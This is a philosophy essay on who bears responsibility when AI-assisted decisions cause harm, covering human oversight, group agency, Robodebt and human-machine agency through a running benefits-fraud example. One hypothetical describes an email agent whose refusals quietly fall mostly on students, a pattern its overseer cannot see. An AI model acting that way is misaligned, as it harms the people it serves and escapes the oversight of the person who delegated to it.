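In a much weaker version, a political leader announces that he takes full responsibility but stays in office. Thompson calls this a "familiar ritual" and notes that it often cuts short the search for the people at fault. If a minister did this over the benefits system, the claimant would still not know who set the target.

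Command responsibility depends on the commander's control and knowledge, and both are harder to have with an autonomous weapon than with a platoon. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before using one, including whether the weapon can comply with the law of war in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may not know these things even if a rule makes him responsible.

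### Tracking and tracing

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the same debate about weapons. Campaigners and diplomats agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to press a button but lack the information to press it for a good reason.

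They borrow from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process in them that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go into the street to help someone fails the first requirement, because his phobia stops him from acting on a reason he recognises as strong. A brainwashed person fails the second. The theory doesn't require a will free of all outside causes, whereas Lewis thought responsibility made no sense without one. The theory therefore allows a device to be part of the process through which a person acts.

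Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two requirements into two conditions on a system. The **tracking condition** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They explain "respond" with two hypothetical tests from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If there were children at the target, the system would detect them, and if there were none, it would not report any. A system can fail these tests even if its past results were correct. One image classifier correctly separated wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud model that had learned to flag people who often move house could fail in the same way, even if many of the people it flagged had cheated.

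The condition leaves open whose reasons count. An automated car can follow the traffic laws against its driver's wishes and still be under human control, because it tracks the reasons of legislators. The reasons also don't have to be good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war and gets the result she wanted, the weapon is under her control and she is culpable for the attack.

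The **tracing condition** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver could not control the car when it crashed, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing he would drive.

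A drunk driver's responsibility traces back to his own earlier choice, but when a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to someone else. A pilot, for example, can override the systems that steer modern aircraft away from collisions. Before flying, he has a duty to check, or have someone check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot repeat. If one of them failed and the pilot did nothing wrong, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers therefore also have a duty to build systems that users can check.

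A theory of individual responsibility can clear the operator entirely, and an investigator applying it would have to look at the designers and managers before holding the operator responsible.

Tracing can also fail. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap here, since no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires.

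### Too few people to blame, or too many

Other individualists are slower to conclude that nobody is responsible. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Khomkhunsorn adds that a harm is nobody's fault only if the people involved did not intend it, they were not negligent or reckless, and the accident was entirely beyond their control. The case of the untrained commanders would probably not meet these conditions, since someone sent them out with a weapon they did not understand.

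Maximilian Kiener argues, contrary to Matthias, that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them in practice. This seems to fit the benefits case better than the idea of a gap does. The claimant could name half a dozen people who had some part in her loss, but each of them could point to the others. Having many responsible people does little to help her unless someone has a reason to pick one of them and start asking questions.

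### When there is nothing to approve

AI agents strain the individualist view further, because they may act without a person approving anything. In the philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the time she hoped to save. Over a week, there is a good reason for each refusal, but most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She could not have seen this pattern by checking any single refusal.

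Baum and colleagues' answer is to do much of the overseeing before the agent acts. The person who delegates writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it where the rules give no answer, and when it must hand a matter back to her. After the agent acts, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. This applies the tracking condition. An agent can respond well to immediate reasons, such as a full calendar, and still miss the reasons that come from a person's long-term plans and her role, such as a commitment to her students. The agenda is meant to supply these.

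If the agent does harm, the person who delegated to it owes an answer even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. They also distinguish the ways this can go wrong. She may have specified the agenda badly, the technical system may not have translated it properly, the agent may not have complied, or the inspection may have missed the problem. Where to look for responsibility depends on which of these happened.

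This account holds an individual responsible without assuming that she watched every action. It gives an injured person less than blame would, because it offers an explanation but possibly no culprit. It fits best in workplaces where somebody holds a role whose reasons the agent is supposed to track, as the research leader does. In a ministry, lawyers, managers and a supplier would probably write the agenda together, so the problem of many hands would return at the drafting stage.

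### A person who bears the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people can have a claim to a human decision even when a machine would have decided correctly. She is concerned with high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties towards the person affected, such as judges and doctors. Someone who receives a life sentence, or who learns that an insurer will not cover a life-saving treatment, deserves to have that decision made and delivered by a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A decision made without it, she argues, fails to respect the dignity of the person affected. Handing the decision over also degrades the people who do so, because they stop exercising their own judgment and responsibility.

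This reason for wanting an individual involved does not depend on finding anyone to blame. It also explains why compensation from the ministry might leave the claimant dissatisfied. But it does not support the arrangement she faced. A caseworker who confirms 80 flags a day can hardly appreciate what each one means for the person affected, so his signature provides very little of what Susienka wants from human involvement.

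The argument is also open to an objection about accuracy. If a model made half as many mistakes as caseworkers, many claimants would presumably prefer the model, and it is not clear that respect for their dignity would justify overruling them. Susienka limits her conclusion to some high-stakes decisions and wants public debate to settle which ones. Decisions about a benefit that pays someone's rent seem like reasonable candidates.

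### Who meets the conditions in the benefits case

The caseworker helped to cause the loss, and "a colleague would have done the same" does not excuse him. How much blame he deserves depends on facts the case leaves out. If caseworkers in his office often set doubtful files aside and nobody minds, he could have done so too. If caseworkers who miss the target lose their jobs, an average caseworker could do little more than complain about the target, so he is to blame at most for not complaining.

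The manager who set the target is a better candidate. She had authority over it and could have foreseen that people with six minutes for a file would miss things. The official who set the threshold also made a real choice, since a lower threshold catches more fraud but flags more honest people. At the supplier, the candidates may be the people responsible for specific tasks. According to the Alan Turing Institute's teaching material on AI projects, individuals can be responsible for documenting where the data came from, or for assessing the risks thoroughly, even when nobody can trace responsibility for a system's overall behaviour to one person.

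But suppose none of them meets all the conditions. An engineer at the supplier knows that the model misreads irregular earnings, says so in the manual and assumes that the ministry will deal with it. The manager accepts that the process is her responsibility but has not read the manual and believes the model is accurate. As in the weapons example, each person meets only half of what tracing requires. Thompson would probably say that the manager's ignorance was negligent and that she is still to blame.

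Suppose instead that she had read the manual, tested the target in a careful trial and acted on the results, and that the error came from a fault in the data that nobody could reasonably have found. Then the individualist should say that no one is to blame. Some people will feel that someone must be, but that feeling is not evidence of blame. The claimant can still demand an explanation and her money.

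Individualism is harder to defend when everybody is slightly at fault. For example, an engineer writes a slightly vague note, a manager skims it, a caseworker is tired, and thousands of people lose their income. Thompson concedes that even after investigators have assigned all the blame that individuals deserve, the harm may exceed the sum of what they did.

### More power for overseers, or different individuals

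Critics object that most overseers have less power than individualism requires. The caseworker cannot see how the model works, change its threshold or give himself more time. Holding him responsible as though he could would violate the individualist's own conditions for blame.

An individualist can accept all of this as a criticism of how the job is designed rather than of individual responsibility. Thompson says that organisations should specify which individuals are responsible for which decisions and give them the independence and information they need. For the caseworker, that would mean more time per file, access to the data behind each flag and protection if he rejects many flags. Experiments would have to test whether overseers with these advantages catch many more errors. If they don't, the reform will have made it fairer to blame overseers without making decisions much safer.

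The other reply is to look for individuals who already have the power. Thompson himself acknowledges that in large organisations the people who knew about a defect often could not fix it, while those with the power to do so were often unaware of it, although they usually should have known. His remedy is to appoint named people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. He calls them overseers too, but they oversee the organisation's structure rather than single decisions. In the ministry, one official might receive the error figures every month and have the authority to change both the threshold and the target. That official could then be asked why the same mistake was still costing people their income a year later.

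Thompson wants such people to be independent and well informed, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because the best information comes from years inside the organisation and friendships with colleagues. The remedy also helps the next claimant, by giving her someone to blame, much more than it helps the one who has already lost her income. And the official could answer only for what she was able to change. If the ministry's budget did not pay for enough caseworkers, the most important decision would have come from a cabinet or a parliament, where many people voted and none decided alone.

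## The case for holding institutions and organised groups responsible

When a parliament passes a budget that pays for too few caseworkers, an individualist has to trace the decision to the members who voted for it, each with one vote among hundreds. Defenders of group responsibility think this can overlook the body that made the decision, because a parliament, ministry or company can itself be at fault. In their view, whether a group can be at fault depends on how it makes decisions.

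### A verdict that most of the panel rejects

A group's judgment can differ from the judgments of most of its members, and a small vote is enough to show how. Suppose the ministry stops relying on one caseworker and sends each suspected fraud to three assessors, one of them an AI system. Its rules say that a claimant committed fraud only if her form understated her income and she knew her true income when she signed it. The assessors answer as follows:

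| Assessor | Did the form understate her income? | Did she know her true income? | Was it fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The second official thinks late payslips left the claimant unsure what she had earned. The AI system classifies one of the payments as a refund, so it marks the form as accurate. Each assessor's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not, because most assessors accept each part of the charge but most reject the charge as a whole.

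The ministry has to send the claimant one letter with consistent reasons. If the panel votes only on whether she committed fraud, it clears her but cannot say which part of the charge failed. If it votes on the two parts and combines the results, it finds her guilty, although two of the three assessors reached the opposite conclusion. The AI system is one of those two, but its vote broke the officials' tie on whether she knew her income.

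Suppose fraud also has a third requirement, that she was receiving benefits at the time, and each assessor rejects a different one of the three. Each requirement still passes by two votes to one, so the panel finds fraud even though none of its members believes she committed it. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) points out that theorems about voting show this difficulty is general.

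If the verdict is wrong, it seems odd to blame the two assessors who disagreed with it. An individualist would probably blame the official who chose the voting rule. But she may have had a good reason, because claimants deserve an explanation that makes sense, and she could not have foreseen this case. The example shows that a panel's judgment is not always a summary of its members' opinions, but it does not yet show that a panel can deserve blame.

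### Which bodies count as agents

Three assessors who meet once are hardly an agent. List, who developed the theory with the philosopher Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011), holds that an agent must have beliefs about how things are, have goals, and be able to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. Someone who thinks there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A ministry can meet them too, if it keeps records of who is claiming, has a policy of reducing fraud, and sends letters to carry out that policy. Its records and policy remain when the staff change.

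Sceptics regard talk of what a company believes and wants as shorthand for what its managers believe and want. List replies that social scientists cannot do without such talk. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as an agent that maximises profit, and scholars of the Cold War model the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. He argues that if the best explanation of something's behaviour requires it to have a certain property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property, and physicists believe in gravity for the same kind of reason.

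The argument would fail if a theory about individuals could explain as much. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts group agency with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how humans evolved to coordinate their intentions. That work might well be enough to explain a hunting party. It seems less likely to replace talk of a tax office's policy, because nobody predicts what the office will do by studying the intentions of thousands of clerks.

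List's conditions exclude many groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike, even though the workers act together for a shared purpose. Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, explains that such groups lack a procedure for making decisions as a group. Members of the fossil fuel lobby share a goal and respond to one another, but the lobby has no such procedure, whereas a company does. Collins imagines that half of Coca-Cola's board wants to call the plastic waste in the Pacific "regrettable" and the other half wants "deplorable". The board settles on "awful", which no director would have chosen alone.

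Collins argues that a group without such a procedure cannot have duties, because it has no way to reach a decision based on moral reasons. The supplier and the ministry in the benefits case have such procedures, but "the AI industry" does not. Anyone who says the AI industry ought to test its models properly therefore has to say which companies should do what.

### How an organisation can be at fault

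A dog is an agent, but people don't hold it morally responsible for biting someone. List holds that a morally responsible agent needs knowledge and control, and must also be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments.

The hardest condition for organisations to meet is the ability to make moral judgments. List thinks some companies meet it, since they have compliance departments and ethics committees whose judgments can change what the company does. Pettit calls such organisations "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. List argues that the organisation only has to respond, by whatever mechanism, even if the people inside it do all the reasoning. If he is right, the ministry's panel might be fit for blame even though one of its members is a machine with no grasp of right and wrong. Philosophers have only begun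 to discuss such cases. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

If only conversable organisations can be held responsible, a badly organised one would seem to escape blame. A ministry isn't conversable, for example, if every complaint goes to a clerk who can change nothing. List's answer is that regulators should license powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible, and enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they do.

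List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to explain why an organisation's fault should be counted as well as that of its members. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Unlike the harm a storm causes, this harm came from the actions of an agent, and List thinks the law should have treated the company as one. He therefore supports both civil and criminal liability for organisations.

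Members remain responsible when they carry out a group's decision knowingly and freely, when they authorise it, or when they design the organisation that produces it. In the benefits case, this could include a caseworker who knew the flags were unreliable, the minister, and the official who designed the process. It would not include the person who posts the letters, even though the ministry could not act without someone to post them.

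Collins also takes an argument from List and the philosopher Peter Menzies, which is about causation rather than blame. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson card. It pecks because the card is red. "Because the card is crimson" is too specific an explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card as well. Similarly, the caseworker who confirmed the flag is too specific an explanation if any colleague with the same target would have confirmed it. The office's limit of six minutes per file made the difference.

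### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It relied on simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called it "neither fair nor legal".

The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but entitlement to benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, when she earned nothing. The scheme would average her income to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported no income.

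Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. Under the scheme, the department wrote to the person and left her to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If she did not reply, the system could calculate a debt from the average. The government eventually repaid more than 700 million Australian dollars to hundreds of thousands of people.

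The choices of individual caseworkers don't explain this. In many cases no caseworker assessed the debt, and one who corrected a single file would have left the method in place for everyone else. Over several years, the department seems to have acted much more like an agent with a policy. One department had legal advice from 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation, but another department ran the scheme. When tribunal members ruled against debts of this kind, officials neither appealed nor stopped using the method.

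Still, Robodebt does not show that individuals were blameless. The Commission found that the Cabinet proposal left out the legal problem, and it severely criticised ministers and senior officials by name. In a sealed chapter, it recommended that authorities consider civil action or prosecution against individuals. An individualist can accept all of this. The case is strong evidence against looking for responsibility among caseworkers, but much weaker evidence that some of the blame belonged to the department rather than to anyone in it.

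Private companies can be answerable in the same way. At an Australian hearing in October 2026, OpenAI answered as a company for what its AI agent had done.

### Machines as a kind of company

List suggests that a group agent is already a kind of artificial intelligence, made up of people and procedures instead of circuits. If a company can be fit to be held responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be, although in 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short.

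A company can act only if some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need no human action once it is running. Its designers influence it roughly as parents influence a child, and parents do not normally answer for what their adult children do. List cautions that a machine is not shown to be responsible just because no human being is fully to blame, however convenient it would be to blame the machine, in the same way that a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it causes just because nobody else is.

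He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or a legal representative has taken over full responsibility for it. Where neither people nor machines are at fault, owners or operators could be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay anyway. The purpose is to stop organisations from escaping the consequences by blaming the algorithm.

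*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that a requirement to build "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can fill a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. That seems right about blame. If the supplier signs a contract to pay for the fraud model's mistakes, it becomes liable for them, but signing does not make it guilty of anything. A claimant who is behind with her rent may still care more about being paid than about who is to blame.

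Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because no payment makes up for a death. Isaac Taylor, a philosopher at Stockholm University, applied the idea of group agency to these weapons in *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021). An army, a defence ministry and a manufacturer all have procedures for making decisions, so each could be a group agent even if no single officer or engineer understood the weapon well enough to deserve blame.

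But in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Taylor concludes that collective responsibility does little to fill the responsibility gap left by AI, because existing theories either do not apply to these cases or provide a kind of responsibility that does not remove the costs of having nobody responsible. For example, the widow of a man killed by mistake may want someone to feel remorse, but a ministry can apologise to her without feeling any.

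Wood (2024) replied that the responsibility gap will rarely arise, because in almost all cases one or more people decide to deploy the weapon and are obviously responsible for what follows. This argument works well for a weapon that a commander launches on a particular day, but less well for a fraud model that runs for years under a succession of ministers, none of whom decided to introduce it.

### Making the institution justify the system

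An institution can have duties to check its AI systems even if philosophers never agree on whether it can be guilty. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives a reason to put more weight on these duties. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty of them restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

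Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most research suggests people cannot do what the policies require. Bans on solely automated decisions can be avoided by having a person approve the output as a formality, a loophole that the CJEU narrowed in the SCHUFA judgment. People with real discretion often overrule an algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Policies that call for meaningful human input tend to recommend explaining the algorithm's output, but in some studies explanations made people trust incorrect advice more.

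The second flaw is that the policies make bad systems look safe and shift blame down to the staff who operate them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the police investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the operators because they put such a system into use. An individualist could accept this conclusion about the chief, since he is one person.

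Better overseers would not remove this second flaw. An accurate, closely supervised system can still serve an unjust purpose, and good supervision makes it harder for critics to argue that the agency should not use the system at all.

Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, the agency has to justify the system in writing. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", which for Green includes facial recognition by police. It must then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

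- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide alone.
- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should have a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

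If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must test the combination beforehand, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. It must also plan how to monitor them afterwards.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it before the agency can use the system. Green based this stage on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

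Under this proposal, the ministry would have to show that caseworkers with six minutes for each file catch the model's mistakes before it flagged any claims. If it couldn't, it might have to give them more time or drop the model. Public approval is a weaker protection, because voters may like a harsh system, particularly when it affects people who claim benefits. Robodebt went through Cabinet, but a published report on its method would have given outside lawyers a chance to object before the first letters went out.

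In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake lawmakers make, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who lacks that weakness, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But human-machine systems have problems of their own, so Crootof and colleagues want regulation to cover the whole system, including the technology, the staff and the organisation around them. They draw examples from the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should make decisions, partly because they generally disagree with one another.

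They also want lawmakers to say what the person in the loop is for. If the caseworker is there to correct errors, he needs time and information. If he is there to slow the process down, a target of 80 cases a day defeats that purpose. If he is there so that someone is accountable, the ministry should tell him before he takes the job.

These reforms would do little for someone a system has already harmed. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* deals with compensation for such harm. People at AI companies select the data, design the system, and test and tune it, but an injured person often has few legal options against those companies. Contracts limit the companies' liability, and several organisations may stand between the developer and the harm. Tschider proposes a regulatory scheme that would move liability from the humans in the loop, such as the caseworker in the benefits case, to the humans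 outside it, such as the people who built the model.

### Who escapes and who pays

The most common worry about blaming groups is that it protects guilty individuals. Thompson rejected collective models partly because they treat the official who protested like the one who went along. List's account of group agency avoids this in theory, because it adds the organisation's responsibility to that of the members who carried out, authorised or designed what it did. In practice, guilty individuals can still escape blame. A company may accept a fine to end an investigation, and prosecutors may agree because a fine is easier than working out who knew what. The Robodebt inquiry described how an institution failed and still named people, but the Commission had unusual powers to demand documents and question witnesses.

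A second objection is that punishing a group harms members who did nothing wrong. A fine on a company costs its shareholders money, and some employees may lose their jobs, including people who argued against the decision. Fining a ministry makes even less sense, because the money comes from taxpayers, one of whom may be the claimant, and goes back to the state.

People can have a duty to help repair a harm even if they don't share the guilt for it. In *Filling collective duty gaps*, Collins (2017) discusses cases in which a group has caused harm but too few of its members did anything that would justify making them put it right. She argues that duties to fill such gaps can be defended against the objections that they are unfair or too demanding, but that they still need a positive justification. There seems to be one when the state has wrongly withheld benefits. The state has money that belonged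 to the claimant, so repaying it takes nothing from taxpayers that they were entitled to.

That argument justifies repayment but not an additional fine. It would usually be better to make a public body like the ministry repay the money and change its procedures, or to take away its permission to use the system.

The hardest cases are those in which the group had little control. Collins points out that a group cannot have a duty to do what it is unable to do. She adds that companies in a fiercely competitive market may deserve little blame for a harmful practice that they need in order to survive, although very profitable ones have less of an excuse. If a statute requires the ministry to use a particular model and fixes the number of caseworkers, List's conditions would excuse the ministry, as they would excuse a person, and the blame would move to the parliament, which is also an organised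 group. If instead the ministry signed a contract that let the supplier keep the model's workings secret, it chose to give up control, and its responsibility traces back to that choice, as the drunk driver's does.

Sometimes there is no larger body to blame. For example, a dozen small suppliers in different countries, all under pressure to keep prices low, might train their models on the same faulty public data. Each trusts the data because the others have used it without trouble, and nobody has the task of checking it. Collins suspects that in such cases people blame "the companies" partly because they want someone to blame for a large harm. The suppliers have no common procedure, so they had no duty as a group. They could set up a joint body to test the data, and if that body later tested it badly, there would be a group agent to blame.

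## The case for treating people and machines as one deciding unit

The dozen suppliers who trained on the same faulty data shared no procedure, but each was a separate company that could have chosen other data. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that people can be separated from software so neatly. They think people and machines decide as a unit, and that anyone who separates out the people to blame them will misdescribe what happened.

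### No separate human to put in the loop

Suppose the supplier in the benefits case retrains its model every year on the ministry's records, in which every flag confirmed by a caseworker counts as fraud. When a caseworker wrongly confirms a flag on a claimant with irregular earnings, her file trains the next model to associate irregular earnings with fraud, and it flags more people like her. New caseworkers learn what fraud looks like mainly from the flags, so they confirm most of them. The ministry concludes that the model is accurate and lowers the threshold for flagging. After a few years, nobody can tell whether the suspicion of irregular earnings began with the caseworkers or the model.

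The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls technologies "active mediators" because they help shape what people perceive and do. For example, a search engine's ranking affects what its users see.

In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the political geographer Louise Amoore applies this idea to machine learning in surgery, policing and war. One of her cases is a British cancer hospital where surgeons operate with a robot called da Vinci. Surgeon and robot make each cut together. According to Jeffery's (2021) review, *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, she concludes that neither can be accountable alone, and that ethics has to deal with a new "composite form of being". The people who made the software are also hard to single out, because engineers keep updating it, it includes algorithms made by other people, and it has learned from thousands of earlier interactions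 between people and algorithms.

Amoore's other main case is the military drone. In the abstract of *The Attentiveness of Machines*, she connects it to surgery through Dex-Net, an algorithm that learns the shapes of objects so that a robot can grasp them. She treats recognising an organ in noisy data and recognising a civilian in a partly blocked drone image as versions of the same problem. In both, the machine's response depends on a mass of past data that nobody can recover.

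Amoore writes in *On Intuition* that legal cases "persistently seek an identifiable human subject", such as a surgeon who made an error or a drone pilot or analyst who chose the wrong target. This person is often called the human in the loop. She quotes the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who wrote in 1999 that the danger lies not in the posthuman but in grafting it onto "a liberal humanist view of the subject". The posthuman is a being with no clear boundary between human and machine, while the liberal subject is an individual with a will of his own, separate from his tools. On Amoore's view, a court does this grafting when it treats an analyst as though she had simply looked and decided, even though her software selected and sharpened every image.

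Individualists can accept much of this. An analyst's human teachers also shaped how she sees, and she is still responsible for what she does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow a device to be part of the process through which a person acts. The feedback between caseworkers and model is a better argument for not relying on the caseworker as an independent check, since he may have learned the model's mistakes, than for treating the two as one unit. It does not show that he is no longer a separate person who could have read the file.

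### What Amoore asks for instead

Amoore thinks the popular remedy of publishing source code is misdirected, because a trained model's behaviour also depends on its data and on adjustments that continue after the code is written. A New York City bill of 2017 would have required such publication for automated decisions. Guha, in *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, explains that Amoore would look at the "forks", the points where the system could have gone another way before it produced a single output.

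She does not expect to find a complete account there, because her ethics starts from the idea that neither people nor algorithms can fully explain themselves. She wants the doubt behind a decision to stay visible and a model's weights to be treated as a political matter. Jeffery notes that in counterterrorism, changing the weights alters the rate of false alarms, which could mean more civilian deaths.

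In the benefits case, this might mean telling the caseworker how close a score was to the threshold and what else could explain the claimant's earnings. The ministry might also have to defend in public how many honest people it is prepared to flag for each person who cheats. These would be improvements, but Amoore doesn't propose them. Her book stops short of policy, which Jeffery counts among its merits. In *Ethics and feature detection*, Coyne (2021) quotes her view that ethical and political life is about "irresolvable struggles". He places responsibility somewhere among those who design, select, adjust and use the algorithms and those who choose the training data, but this doesn't tell a claimant who has lost her income where to send a complaint.

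Other readers have made the same point. McElroy, reviewing the book, asks how anyone would identify an algorithm's many authors and reduce the harm it does. McElroy gives the counterexample of Brooklyn tenants who organised and stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition in their building. They did not have to settle who the system's author was, because they knew who wanted to install it. In a forum of critics that Dwyer and O'Grady introduce in *Cloud Ethics*, Pip Thornton wants more attention paid to the technology companies that own these systems and profit from them.

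### A person with a tool

F. Allan Hanson, of the University of Kansas, argues in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009) that if an action needs several participants, human or not, then all of them together are the agent that performs it and is responsible for it. He calls such combinations extended agencies, and their responsibility "joint responsibility". When a student looks up a book in an online catalogue, the agent is the student plus the database, hardware and software. Hanson's main example is Eurotransplant, whose computers rank patients waiting for donor organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance and the balance between countries.

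Hanson does not claim that a machine can be responsible on its own. Suppose two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that only the two people acted freely and knew what they were doing. But nobody can be responsible for running the victim down unless it happened, and it could not have happened without the car. He concludes that the two people and the car are responsible together.

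The conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be necessary for a wrong without sharing responsibility for it. The murder also needed a victim who ran into the street, and he does not share responsibility for his own death. Hanson sets aside factors that hardly matter, such as the make of the car, and factors that are always present, such as gravity, but the victim is neither. Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, had treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, which makes it easier to move from being necessary to being responsible. The philosopher Ronald Giere replied in a comment called "Human Moral Responsibility Is Moral Responsibility Enough".

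Hanson's second argument concerns cases where nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's. He thinks separating them would eventually become impossible if Eurotransplant's system learned from experience. He admits that this difficulty is practical, but says people already hold a person responsible as a whole without working out how much of an action came from genes, upbringing or a passing impulse. This is a better argument, although a person, unlike Eurotransplant, can hear the criticism and reply to it as a whole.

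He also asks why the same woman has more responsibility in a car than on a bicycle, and far more as a president who can order a nuclear attack. He thinks it is because she is part of a different agent in each case. A simpler, individualist answer is that her duty to take care grows with the harm she could do.

Hanson is more persuasive about sanctions. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up the combination of driver and car, and parents do the same when they take a toy away from a child who is hitting someone with it. A regulator could similarly forbid the ministry to use this model with six-minute reviews, but allow the model with longer reviews, or caseworkers without the model. It would not have to decide first whether the model or the caseworker was the faulty part.

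### Full responsibility for everyone who contributed

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, also starts from the network of people and machines, but he assigns responsibility to its members. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) addresses harms that result from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. Looking at intentions doesn't help assign responsibility for such harms. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and together these cause a third, it does not follow that they meant to cause the third. The supplier's engineers meant to build a fraud detector and the manager meant to clear a backlog, but neither meant to take an honest claimant's income.

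Floridi therefore begins with the person or system that suffers the harm. Ethics, he writes, can focus on the cook, the cooking or the cooked, and he chooses the cooked. His procedure borrows from the way engineers train neural networks, where an error in the output leads to corrections back through the whole network. Applied to the benefits case, it has five steps:

1. Identify the harm, which is that the ministry stopped an honest claimant's payments.
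2. Identify everyone who helped to cause it. This includes the engineers, the official who set the threshold, the manager who set the target and the caseworker.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible, whatever they intended. They do not each get a fraction.
4. Correct the outcome. Anyone who can show that he or she was not involved drops out, such as an engineer who worked on a different product. The others change what they can, for example by retraining the model, raising the threshold or allowing more time per file.
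5. Repeat this until the results are acceptable.

Floridi hopes that if everyone knows about the rule in advance, and knows that the others know, they will restrain themselves and each other and so prevent the harm. Individuals can still be blamed in the ordinary way. If the manager knew that six minutes was too short, she did something wrong in itself and is to blame for it.

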